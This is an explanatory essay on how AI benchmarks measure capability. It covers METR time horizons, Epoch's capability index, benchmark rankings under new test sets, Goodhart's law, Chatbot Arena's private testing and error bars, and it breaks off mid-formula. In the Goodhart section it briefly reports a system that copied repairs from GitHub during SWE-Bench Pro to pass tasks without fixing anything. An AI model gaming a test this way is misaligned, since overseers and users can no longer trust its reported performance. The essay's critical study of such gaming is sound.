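METR's time horizon, the human working time of tasks on which a system succeeds half the time, has a unit that people already understand. METR gathers tasks, most of them in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times skilled people on them. It then runs each system on the whole set. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, gives the curve that METR fits to the results:

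P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(log *h* − log *t*))).

Here *t* is the time a person needs and *h* is the system's horizon. This is the item response formula again, with log *h* as the ability and log *t* as the difficulty. METR measures the difficulty by timing people, whereas Epoch has to infer it from the systems' scores.

Suppose a system has a horizon of four hours, and α is 0.6 for each doubling of task length.

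| Human working time | 15 minutes | 1 hour | 4 hours | 16 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the system succeeds | 92% | 77% | 50% | 23% |

This system fails almost a quarter of the tasks that take a person an hour. It succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks that take a person about 48 minutes or less, which is why METR also reports an 80% horizon. The horizon does not measure the system's own working time, since the system might finish a four-hour task in ten minutes.

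Lewis gives horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes, about twelve hours, for Claude Opus 4.6. Estimates this long are very uncertain. A horizon also leaves out how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. One system might do every task under an hour and none over an hour, while another with the same horizon succeeds less and less often as tasks lengthen from ten minutes to ten hours. METR has repeatedly warned that its tasks are tidier than most real work and that results on them don't carry over directly to other kinds of work. Its study of maintainers' verdicts on software repairs supports this.

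### Why the tests agree

All three measures summarise past systems well. Whether they will also describe a new kind of system depends on why systems that score well on one test tend to score well on others. Epoch's analyst describes two possible explanations. In a "deep" world, one ability governs success on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because customers want all of them and developers work on each. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world. The analyst takes the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its systems did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics.

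Size is another possible common cause. Larger AI systems tend to do better on most tests, so a factor that looks like general ability may partly reflect size. Similarly, children with bigger feet know more words because both feet and vocabularies grow with age, but a five-year-old with unusually large feet wouldn't be expected to know more words than other five-year-olds.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tested whether size explains the agreement between tests, using 4,395 openly available systems and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of multiple-choice puzzles. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that size could predict. Size therefore explains some of the agreement, but much of it remains. Many of the systems may also be closely related. An earlier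 study of the same leaderboard, by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac, started with 3,862 systems and had only 591 left after removing redundant ones.

Kearns compared three ways of extracting abilities from the scores:

- A latent factor model, which allows for errors peculiar to each task but ignores size.
- An "observational scaling law", a method from Yangjun Ruan and colleagues. It builds abilities from weighted sums of scores, without allowing for such errors, and uses them to predict results on other tasks.
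- Kearns's own "structured capabilities model", which allows for the errors and also makes each ability depend on the logarithm of size.

In the ordinary factor model, one dominant factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the tasks shared, while in the structured model the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was a proxy for size, and that the "artificial general ability" Ilić and Gignac reported was probably one too.

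The thesis's results cast doubt on this explanation. Kearns also fitted a version that ignored size but converted the scores to something close to log-odds, as an item response curve does. Its three largest factors had 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same as in the structured model. The conversion, rather than the information about size, therefore seems to have broken up the dominant factor. Whether one number appears to sum up these systems depends partly on the scale used for the scores.

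To test prediction, Kearns then held out each of the 19 tasks in turn, estimated abilities from the other 18, fitted them to the lowest 80% of scores on the held-out task, and predicted the top 20%.

| Method | Average squared error on the top scores |
|---|---|
| Structured capabilities | 1.16 |
| Observational scaling law | 1.47 |
| Size alone | 3.56 |

The structured model had the lower error on 12 of the 19 tasks, but its lead over the scaling law was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.637). That test treated the two sets of errors as unrelated, although they come from the same tasks. Comparing the methods task by task gives a *p* of about 0.18, which is still weak evidence. One task, working out when someone was free during a day, accounts for about 70% of the difference in average error.

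The larger gap in the table is more informative. Both methods that used other scores did much better than size alone, so a system's results on 18 tasks give information about its result on the next one that its size doesn't. This supports composite indices, but only for multiple-choice puzzles from one collection.

Nearly all the systems in these studies learned from large collections of general text, so the results don't show what will happen when a developer trains a system differently. If a developer trained a small system almost entirely on chemistry, someone who used the old correlations to predict its translation ability from its chemistry scores would overestimate it. AlphaGo is an extreme case, since it played Go better than any person and could do nothing else. Epoch's analyst suggests checking whether an unusual new benchmark follows the general factor, but points out that outsiders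 don't know what a system was trained on, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual for it.

### Whether the steps are equal

People also use composite measures to judge how fast AI is improving, which requires equal steps on the scale. Epoch says in its FAQ that the steps are equal, at least in theory, so a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Lewis disputes this, arguing that no measure of AI ability has steps of known size. One upgrade looks very different on two of the scales.

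| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | 150.0 | 155.0 | 5.0 points |
| Time horizon | 293 minutes | 719 minutes | 426 minutes |

On the ECI, the upgrade from Opus 4.5 is about a fifth of the gain from the first GPT-4 to Opus 4.5. In minutes, the horizon rose from 293 to 719, which is more than all the progress since the first computers had added before. Few people would believe that ability grew that much in one upgrade. The two measures are consistent. When Epoch launched the index, it estimated that five ECI points went with roughly one doubling of the horizon, and 293 to 719 minutes is 1.3 doublings. A steady rise in ECI is therefore an exponential rise in minutes, and we can't tell from the results whether ability itself rises steadily or exponentially.

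A fitted scale can be stretched by any increasing function without changing the scores it predicts, as long as each benchmark's curve is redrawn to match. The order of the systems also stays the same, but the gaps between them change. Epoch rules out most such stretching by assuming that every benchmark has a logistic curve, but the data offer little support for that choice over some others. Lewis points out that *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the ECI, also tried a straight line cut off at the top and bottom, which fitted about equally well (an R² of 0.868, against 0.864 for the logistic curve).

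This matters most for an apparent acceleration in 2024. Epoch finds that the top ECI score among ordinary systems rose by 6 points a year. Among reasoning systems, which write out extended working before they answer, it has risen by 14 points a year since the first appeared in September 2024. METR's time horizons also began to rise faster at about that time.

Lewis suggests that a change in the tests could produce both bends. Suppose ability rises by one unit every year, and each unit adds 0.5 to the log-odds of success on older tests but 1 on newer ones. The yearly gain in log-odds will then double when the new tests arrive. Many new benchmarks on mathematics, coding and reasoning appeared from 2024, and in Lewis's analysis of an earlier version of the ECI, their slopes averaged about 1.5 times those of older benchmarks. METR's task set similarly changes from very short software tasks to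 longer ones, and the bend in its curve comes near that point.

Epoch's method allows for this, because it fits a slope to each benchmark. Lewis accepts that the correction works if all the curves have the same basic shape, but doubts that they do. He calls his own evidence far from conclusive, since the same pattern would appear if progress really had sped up while the tests happened to become sharper.

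In Epoch's table, the best score by an ordinary system rose only 2.6 points in the fourteen months from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, then 8.8 points in the nine and a half months to GPT-4.5. If that speed-up is real, reasoning can't be the only cause of the bend. Developers could have found other improvements by mid-2024, or the same improvement could add more points above about 129. But GPT-4's interval is more than nine points wide, so the slow start may be an error.

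A better-calibrated scale would answer part of Lewis's objection. If test makers could build benchmarks that all had the same slope, as the Rasch model requires, one unit of ability would multiply the odds of success by the same amount on every question, and the steps on the scale would be equal in that sense. Lewis grants this but replies that they would only be equal steps in answering questions. A system that beats another in 999 of 1,000 coding contests has odds of 999 to 1, but nobody would conclude that it is 999 times as good at programming.

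Epoch AI defends the speed-up by citing agreement between measures. It compared four and found a clear acceleration in several, but cautioned that this may not extend beyond programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. According to Lewis, the exception was WeirdML. WeirdML is a single benchmark that doesn't combine older and newer tests, so its steady rise fits his explanation, though one benchmark is weak evidence.

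The ECI's forecasts can be tested without assuming that its steps are equal. A system at 145.4 should score 50% on both WeirdML and ARC-AGI. If the top ECI score rises 14 points from there in a year, the best system should then score about 75% on WeirdML and 95% on ARC-AGI. If new systems keep meeting such forecasts, the index is useful for planning, whether or not its steps are equal. Accurate forecasts would not show that they are equal, because an unevenly stretched scale would make the same forecasts once the curves and trend were redrawn to fit it.

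Units from outside the test, such as minutes or dollars, come closest to what people want to know. An employer knows what an hour of work costs, so a horizon in minutes is more useful than a score in points. But the minutes depend on whom METR times. On tasks from METR's own code, its staff were about ten times as fast as the outside programmers it hired, so a task that takes a newcomer two hours may take an insider twelve minutes. Lewis also notes that horizons grew from about one hour to about five in 2025 and 2026, while METR's estimates of AI's effect on programmers' speed went from a 20% loss to an uncertain 20% gain. He thinks money is probably the least bad unit. If a firm will pay $200 a month more for a new system, it values the upgrade at that much or more, although the price doesn't show how much more capable the system is.

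## When a ranking holds under new conditions, and when competition breaks it

Someone who only wants the better of two systems can ignore much of the dispute about equal steps, provided that the order holds outside the test. After its March test, the lamp company might expect any of three things to carry over to December:

- The order: System B will do better than System C.
- The level: System B will pass about 83% of the letters.
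- The ability: System B understands customers.

If December's letters are harder for both systems, their pass rates might fall from 83% and 75% to 70% and 62%. The earlier scores would then overstate both pass rates but still rank the systems correctly. If both pass rates stayed the same, the order would too. Even stable scores and rankings wouldn't establish the claim about ability, because both systems could be recognising the same stock phrases every month. Either would then give a poor reply to a customer who wrote in an unusual way.

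In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Moritz Hardt argues that benchmarks reliably rank models but don't reliably measure how well each one performs. He calls rankings, rather than scores, the "primary scientific export" of benchmarks. His evidence comes mostly from models that classify photographs.

### New photographs for ImageNet

By 2019 researchers had competed on the same ImageNet photographs for almost ten years, and their classifiers might have come to fit those particular pictures. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, repeated the original procedure to make a new test set. They collected photographs uploaded to Flickr in about the same years as the originals. Paid online workers viewed these in grids of 48 and picked out the ones that belonged to a named category, with at least ten workers seeing each photograph.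 The team then chose ten photographs for each of the 1,000 categories, matching how often the workers picked the original ones, and removed mistakes by hand.

These are the results for five of the classifiers.

| Classifier | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original place | New place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet-A | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
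| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

PNASNet and NASNet-A scored almost the same on the new photographs, so chance could easily explain why they swapped places, but it does not explain the fall in scores. When a classifier could make five guesses, the best accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, which is between the winning results of 2013 and 2014. The old scores therefore overstated progress by about five years, although the ranking stayed almost the same.

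The new scores lay close to a straight line:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points.

Each extra point on the old test went with about 1.1 extra points on the new one. If developers had only been fitting their classifiers to the old photographs, the later classifiers would have gained less on the new ones. But Recht and colleagues couldn't rule out that reusing the old test had inflated every classifier's score on it by the same amount.

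They think the new photographs were a little harder. They made two more test sets from the same pool, using photographs that the workers had picked more often. Accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original test when workers had picked the photographs 73% of the time on average, 3.2 points lower at 85%, and 2.1 points higher at 93%. The researchers had checked the labels in all three sets. So a detail of the selection that few users would hear about moved the scores by 14 points, roughly the whole range among the networks that came after AlexNet.

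Recht and colleagues also offer a simple model of how the scores could fall without changing the order. Each classifier has a skill *s*, and the difficulty of the photographs follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The expected accuracy is

Φ((*s* − μ) / √(σ² + 1)),

where Φ(*z*) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below *z*. Suppose the variance is 1, and two classifiers have skills of 1.5 and 1.0. With a mean difficulty of 0, they get 86% and 76%. If the mean difficulty rises to 0.5, they get 76% and 64%. The more skilful classifier stays ahead at any difficulty, because this model has only one kind of skill. With two kinds, a test that called for a different mix could reverse the order, as more letters about lamps would do for the manager's Systems A and B.

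The claim about ability held up worst. Reports that classifiers had reached human-level accuracy suggested that they could recognise objects as well as people. Recht and colleagues also rebuilt the test for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures, and the classifiers' accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points. People did about as well on the new pictures as on the old ones, even among the pictures that were hardest for the classifiers.

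### A dataset built to be different

The new ImageNet test had the same source, categories and labelling procedure as the old one, and Recht and colleagues tried the same trained classifiers on it. In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) changed all of these. They chose 1,000 categories that ImageNet lacks, such as cleats, and took 1,000 pictures for each from a large web crawl. A program labelled the pictures by matching their captions to dictionary definitions of the categories, and no person checked the labels, so many are wrong.

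They then trained nine influential network designs, from AlexNet (2012) to ConvNeXt (2022), from scratch on these pictures. Accuracy ranged from about 40% to 60%, compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet, but the nine designs ranked in the same order on both datasets. Their relative gains also matched, with the best design about 1.5 times as accurate as AlexNet on each. Because the researchers knew the expected order, they could have adjusted a design until it ranked where they expected. To prevent this, they fixed in advance how many settings they would try for each design.

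The evidence is strong for those nine designs, but they may have been an easy case. Salaudeen and Hardt chose designs that software libraries widely offered, and a design that worked only on ImageNet would probably not have become so popular. Kornblith and colleagues had earlier found that the order did not fully carry over to some smaller and older datasets, though the correlation was still strong. The order is also less certain when designs are nearly equal. When Salaudeen and Hardt repeated the training on CIFAR-10, the results of most of the best designs overlapped.

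If Hardt's thesis is right, tests should be built differently. Hardt's group reports, in the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, that when annotators are unreliable, the best policy for ranking systems is to collect only one label per item, presumably because the annotators' time is better spent labeling more items. An evaluator who needs accurate scores as well as a ranking has to worry more about label errors, because wrong labels lower every score.

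A stable ranking also doesn't address Raji and colleagues' objection to treating ImageNet as a measure of progress towards something as vague as "visual understanding". ConvNeXt can outperform AlexNet on every image dataset without having visual understanding.

### Systems that prepared differently

Researchers who competed on ImageNet mostly trained their classifiers on the same photographs, so a better score had to come from a better method. Developers of general AI systems choose their own training data and often keep it secret, and many include material that resembles popular tests. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, distinguish this from contamination, in which the training data includes items from the test itself. They don't regard training on similar material as malpractice. But a system trained on thousands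 of school mathematics problems will probably score higher on a mathematics test than an equally good system that wasn't, even if none of those problems came from the test.

Salaudeen and Hardt evaluated training methods, giving every design the same data so they could attribute any improvement to the design. A public leaderboard evaluates finished systems that differ in design, data and size, and nobody can tell from the ranking which of these made the difference. This hardly matters to a buyer whose work closely resembles the test, since she is paying partly for a system well prepared for that work. A buyer with different work should care, because preparation for the test may not help her at all.

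Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, propose giving every system the same preparation by fine-tuning it (training it further) on the same practice items before each test. They tried this with 61 openly available systems and 24 benchmarks, which took 1,464 fine-tuned versions. They measured agreement between two benchmarks with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of systems that both benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

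| | As released | After the same training |
|---|---|---|
| Average τ between two benchmarks | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Pairs of systems in the same order, if there are no ties | 76% | 88% |
| τ between the two mathematics benchmarks | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Variation in scores along a single dimension | 70% | 86% |

Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 benchmark pairs. The two mathematics benchmarks had ranked nearly a quarter of the pairs of systems in a different order, so a buyer couldn't have solved the problem by picking a benchmark in her own subject.

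Fine-tuning might have created this agreement instead of revealing it. To check, Zhang and colleagues measured how well each system, before any fine-tuning, predicted text from 2025, which none of the systems could have seen in training. Among systems without extra training to follow instructions, this measure agreed well with the rankings after fine-tuning (an average τ of 0.78). Among systems with that training, the average τ was only 0.51.

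Some of the agreement reflects the choice of systems. The largest had about 200 times as many parameters (adjustable numbers) as the smallest, and differences that large will show up on almost any test. Zhang and colleagues also left out six benchmarks on which the fine-tuning had behaved oddly, for example by failing to improve more than a fifth of the systems. They didn't test the largest commercial systems, which outsiders often can't fine-tune. Their method also needs practice items, which many benchmarks lack, although *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports similar gains in agreement from a method that doesn't need them.

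The procedure ranks systems by what they could do after adaptation, which Zhang and colleagues call their potential. A hospital that plans to train a system on its own records needs this ranking, but the lamp company will use its system exactly as the vendor delivers it, so it needs the ordinary test.

Researchers disagree about whether some abilities really appear suddenly as systems grow. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned systems on the same task data so that all were equally prepared, and most of the sudden jumps disappeared, including some that the choice of metric couldn't explain. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems reports that older and newer systems then followed the same scaling law on MMLU, meaning the same curve relating scale to accuracy. Much of the newer systems' apparent advantage at a given scale had come from preparation.

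### Goodhart's law

Competition for a high score is itself a new condition. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people put pressure on it to control something. The later, better-known version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

An evaluator who trusts a score is using a model in which systems with better scores are better systems. If anyone checked this, they probably did so on systems whose developers were not yet competing for the score. Competition produces different systems, and the model may not hold for them.

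In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant described four ways this happens. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises them.

- Regressional: the score is partly error, so whoever picks the highest score tends to pick a large error with it. In an example from *Embedded Agency* (2019), a team drafts basketball players by height alone. It gets tall players, but many of them will be worse at basketball than their height suggests.
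- Extremal: the score goes with the goal over the usual range but not far outside it. Customers may prefer a clerk who apologises once to one who never does, but a system that apologises in every sentence will annoy them.
- Causal: the score and the goal go together without the score causing the goal, so raising the score directly achieves nothing. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be longer, but padding an answer doesn't make it more informative.
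- Adversarial: somebody with other aims manipulates the score. A vendor might recognise the lamp company's test letters and have its own staff write the replies.

The damage depends on the kind of error. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies a measure *M* that equals the goal *G* plus an error ξ. Suppose *G* and ξ are independent and normally distributed, and ξ has a quarter of the variance of *G*. Each extra point of *M* then brings 0.8 points of *G* on average, however high *M* goes. An evaluator who keeps choosing the highest-scoring system will, on average, get systems that fall a little short of their scores but keep improving.

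This changes if very large errors are more common than very large values of the goal. The highest scores then consist mostly of error, and among them a higher *M* can go with a lower *G*. A loophole in a benchmark can produce such errors. For example, the system that copied repairs from GitHub during SWE-Bench Pro could pass hundreds of tasks without repairing anything itself.

### The best of 27

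Regressional error can mislead people even if nobody cheats and no test item leaks. Suppose a developer tests several equally good versions of a system and announces the highest score. The scores differ only by chance, with a standard deviation of 11 points.

| Versions tested | Average excess of the best score, in standard deviations | In points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 |
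| 27 | 2.00 | 22 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 28 |

A single version has about a 2% chance of scoring at least two standard deviations too high. With 27 versions, the chance that at least one does so is 46%. The amount by which the best score is too high grows slowly with the number of versions, so a developer gets most of the benefit from the first ten.

If the developer tests the winner again on fresh items, its expected excess falls to zero. But real versions are rarely equal. If their true quality also varies with a standard deviation of 11 points, the best of 27 will score about 31 points above the average version. Half of that lead is luck and would disappear in a second test.

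### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public website on which anyone can enter a prompt, read two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Its operators convert the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system *i* a strength π*ᵢ* and assumes that it beats system *j* with probability

π*ᵢ* / (π*ᵢ* + π*ⱼ*).

This lets them rank two systems that have never been compared directly, as long as a chain of comparisons with other systems connects the two. Because the prompts keep changing, developers can't memorise a fixed answer key. Within two years of its launch in 2023, the site had become the best-known ranking of language systems.

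Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined about two million of these contests, covering 243 systems from 42 providers. They found that the operators allowed some companies to test several versions privately and publish only the one they preferred. Meta had 27 private versions on the site in the run-up to the release of its Llama 4 systems, and Google had 10 between January and March 2025. (The researchers identified the makers by asking the anonymous systems who had built them, so some attributions may be wrong.)

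To measure the benefit, they entered two identical copies of one system, which scored 1,052 and 1,069. The margins of error imply a standard deviation of about 11 points for each score, so identical copies should differ by 17 points or more about a quarter of the time. A 17-point lead means winning only about 52% of contests, but four other systems ranked between the copies. They also entered two different versions of a larger system, both serious candidates for release. These scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine systems between them.

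Companies with more systems on the site also receive more of its prompts. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%. To test how useful such data could be, they trained three versions of a small system that differed only in the share of their training data that came from the Arena.

| Share of Arena data in the training mix | Win rate on Arena-style prompts | MMLU score |
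|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

They conclude that developers may be overfitting to the Arena. The results fit that conclusion but don't prove it. Training on conversations could make a system more pleasant to talk to without improving its answers to MMLU's multiple-choice questions. An AI judge decided the win rates, so the system may also have learned to write answers that this judge rates highly. Testing the system on other conversations, judged by people who don't use the Arena, would have been a better check than MMLU.

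The mix of prompts also changed while systems were added and withdrawn. The share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. A system that the operators had withdrawn from voting by then kept a score based on mostly English prompts. In a simulation with four systems and two kinds of task, withdrawing one system halfway through such a shift changed the order of the other three.

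LMArena disputed several points in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It put the share of open systems at 40.9% rather than 8.8%. The lower figure leaves out systems such as Llama, whose developers publish the trained program but not everything behind it. *The Leaderboard Illusion* lists these separately at 29.7%, and the two groups together make up nearly 39%, so most of this disagreement is about what to call open. LMArena also rejected the claim that private testing can add 100 points, because the numbers came from a simulation and not from the site. Singh and colleagues report this gain inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 versions in a summary but about 50 points from 20 in the detailed account.

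In response to the main charge, the operators said they rank only the version a company releases and try to meet every request for testing within their capacity, according to The Decoder. They denied that entering many versions automatically gives an advantage. The software developer Simon Willison objected that this misses the point, because a company that can choose its best result from dozens has a strong incentive to game the system.

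Both sides are partly right. If the released version's score rests on votes cast after the company chose it, the half of its lead that came from luck will fade. Any real difference in how much Arena voters like the versions will remain, and a company that tests 27 versions is more likely to find a popular one than a company that tests one. That version deserves its place in a ranking of what Arena voters like, but it deserves less credit when readers use the table to compare companies' ability to build good systems, as many do. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the site, and this conflict of interest matters. But anyone can repeat the arithmetic of selection, and the results of the experiment with identical copies are consistent with it.

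Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every score and limiting each company to perhaps three private versions at a time. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) examines another remedy, in which each company ranks its own versions and no version may receive a higher score than one the company ranked above it. If a company enters 27 identical copies, its highest score is whatever its first choice happened to get, so the other 26 give it no extra chance of a high score. But an unlucky result for the first choice also pulls down the rest, which can give a company a reason to rank its versions dishonestly. The rule also doesn't stop anyone from helping a system by adding well-chosen opponents. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) found that adding ten copies of the most favourable opponent lifted one system by 15 places, though gains of one to seven places were more usual.

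### Whether competition ruins benchmarks

Hardt accepts most criticisms of benchmarks, including that they narrow research, reward gaming and exaggerate what systems can do. He calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". Statisticians advised keeping test data locked away, but researchers put it on the internet. More than 15,000 papers report results on CIFAR-10 alone. If competition always ruined a measure, these tests should have become useless within a few years.

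After almost a decade of competition, a gain on the old ImageNet photographs still went with a slightly larger gain on new ones, and the designs that won on ImageNet also won on ImageNot. A ranking can therefore survive years of open competition. Benchmark results have also corrected researchers' opinions of their own methods. According to Quanta Magazine, a 1987 DARPA speech test showed that the most advanced AI did no better than statistical methods that people considered dumb. Methods that learn from data have since taken over. This record doesn't prove that benchmarks caused the progress, because nobody has seen the same decades without them, and faster computers certainly helped.

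Recht and colleagues suggest two reasons why the ImageNet ranking held. Researchers may have built only on clear improvements, and so learned little from the test about its individual photographs. The classifiers their methods could produce may also have been too alike for any of them to fit the test by accident. Both reasons depend on everyone using similar methods and data.

The fixed training data probably mattered most. If competitors can't change what a system learns from, the easiest way to raise the score is to improve the method, but if they can, it may be easier to train for the test. Singh and colleagues more than doubled a win rate just by changing the training mix. Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, writes that the field knows much more clearly how to raise scores than how to build meaningful benchmarks. Goodhart's law is therefore a greater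 danger for general systems than it was for image classifiers.

*Leaderboard Incentives* makes a related argument with game theory. Each developer has a system whose quality is hidden and can spend money to raise its score on a benchmark. The paper proves that under current rules this game has no Nash equilibrium, which is a set of choices where no developer could gain by changing only its own. Roughly, a developer that is behind can gain by spending a little more, and one that is safely ahead can save money by spending less. If the evaluator instead fine-tunes every system before the test, the game has exactly one equilibrium under mild conditions, in which the scores rank the systems by hidden quality. Extra training for the benchmark then gains a developer little, because every rival's system gets that training anyway.

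Even an accurate ranking can have drawbacks. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) cites work by Donahue and Raghavan showing that ranking systems by plain win rate can push developers towards similar products, while some weighted versions encourage them to specialise. If most voters prefer a general-purpose system with a cheerful tone, every company has a reason to build one, and the top-ranked system may keep improving at other tasks without getting better at translating legal contracts.

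## What context a score needs

Most readers of a leaderboard or a news story see only names and numbers. Suppose a trade magazine tests two AI systems on customer letters and prints the headline "System A scores 82%, System B 80%, so A is better". Readers can't tell from the headline whether the numbers are correct or whether A would also do better on other letters.

Context is the information a reader needs to tell which conclusions a score supports. What counts as context depends on the conclusion. "System A is better than System B" requires far more than "System A passed more of these letters than System B." For most conclusions people want to draw, a reader needs to know the purpose of the test, the items and how the evaluator chose them, the harness, the effort and cost, the spread of the results, any known defects, and what the evaluator compared the score with.

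### What a headline leaves out

At 82%, about 540 of the lamp company's 3,000 letters a week would get bad replies. The system still saves a lot of work if a clerk reads every draft, but without that check, customers receive all 540 bad replies. Princeton University researchers similarly argue in *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) that 90% accuracy may be enough for a system that assists a person but not for one that works alone.

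The choice of items can hide a difference completely. OpenAI reported that its systems o1 and o3 both scored 59% on a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories, which suggests that o3 was no improvement. In that version, a system had to pick one correct answer. The test's makers recommend a harder version, in which it has to find all the correct answers, and there o3 scored 44% and o1 35%, as Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, point out. (The questions had also changed slightly.)

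A reader who doesn't know which harness was used may credit a system with gains that came from the harness. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-Bench Pro in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness. That 9.5-point gap is larger than the 4.9-point spread among six leading systems that all used the standard harness (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, 2026). Changing the harness can also change the ranking. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), GPT-4o tied with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one of the harnesses that come with τ-bench and finished last of three systems in another.

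Many systems also let the user choose how long the system works on a problem. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) counts GPT-5 at high effort and at minimal effort as separate entries for this reason. Suppose the magazine ran System A at its highest setting, for 40 cents a letter, and System B at its default, for 5 cents. The lamp company would pay $1,050 more a week for A and get about 60 more good replies. That is $17.50 for each extra good reply, probably more than it would cost to have a clerk write it.

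Without the spread of the scores, a reader can't tell whether a two-point lead is more than luck.

Developers sometimes disclose a known defect in small print. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) reports that when OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it put an asterisk beside the SWE-Bench Pro score and noted evidence of memorisation. A buyer who sees only the score will take it as the share of unfamiliar bugs the system can fix.

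How alarming or impressive a score looks also depends on what it is compared with. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared its results on six chemistry and biology tests with those of earlier Gemini systems, and a reader could conclude that it was somewhat better. Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of the tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test. For someone worried about biological weapons, that matters much more than an improvement over earlier Gemini systems.

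### How far chance can move a score

If an evaluator draws *n* items at random and a system passes a share *p* of them, the standard error of the score is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

For System B's 80% on 500 letters, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) = 0.018, or about 1.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the score, here from 76.5% to 83.5%. If the magazine repeated the test many times with fresh letters and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the system's long-run pass rate.

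That interval applies to letters like these in general, not just the 500 tested. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's items from accuracy on the wider population of similar items, and warns that two systems may differ significantly on the first but not the second. Someone who cares only about these 500 letters can ignore the uncertainty from how the magazine sampled them, but not the variation between runs.

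The formula also assumes that the items are unrelated. Suppose the 500 letters came from 100 customers who wrote five each. A system that misunderstands a customer's first letter will probably misunderstand the others, so the letters contain less information than 500 separate ones. With groups of *m* items and a correlation *r* between the results within a group, the standard error grows by a factor of

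√(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*).

If *r* is 0.5, the error rises from 1.8 points to 3.1. If the system always passes or fails all five of a customer's letters together, the error rises to 4.0, the same as for 100 unrelated letters. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recalculated the error for DROP, a reading test that asks 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. Accounting for the shared passages raised the error from 0.44 points to 1.34.

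Small tests need a different method for calculating error bars. If a system passes all 20 letters about damaged lamps, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, even though a system with a true pass rate of 86% would pass all 20 about one time in twenty. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, advise against the usual error bars for tests with fewer than a few hundred items.

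Published error bars can mislead, even on large tests. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing found that standard errors from typical evaluation software are 40% to 60% too small. If so, a reported standard error of 1.8 points should be between 3.0 and 4.5. *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* adds that most developers don't clearly label their error bars. A reader who mistakes a standard error of "± 1.8" for a 95% interval will think the score is about twice as precise as it is.

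### Comparing two systems on the same letters

Judged by separate error bars, the magazine's comparison looks inconclusive. The standard errors are 1.7 points for System A and 1.8 for System B. If the two scores came from different letters, the standard error of their difference would be √(1.7² + 1.8²), or 2.5 points, and A's lead of 2 points would have an interval from −2.9 to 6.9.

But both systems answered the same letters, so an unusually hard batch would have lowered both scores. A paired comparison uses this by looking at the difference on each letter. Letters that both systems passed, or both failed, add nothing to the lead. If A alone passed *a* letters and B alone passed *b*, the lead is (*a* − *b*)/*n* and its standard error is

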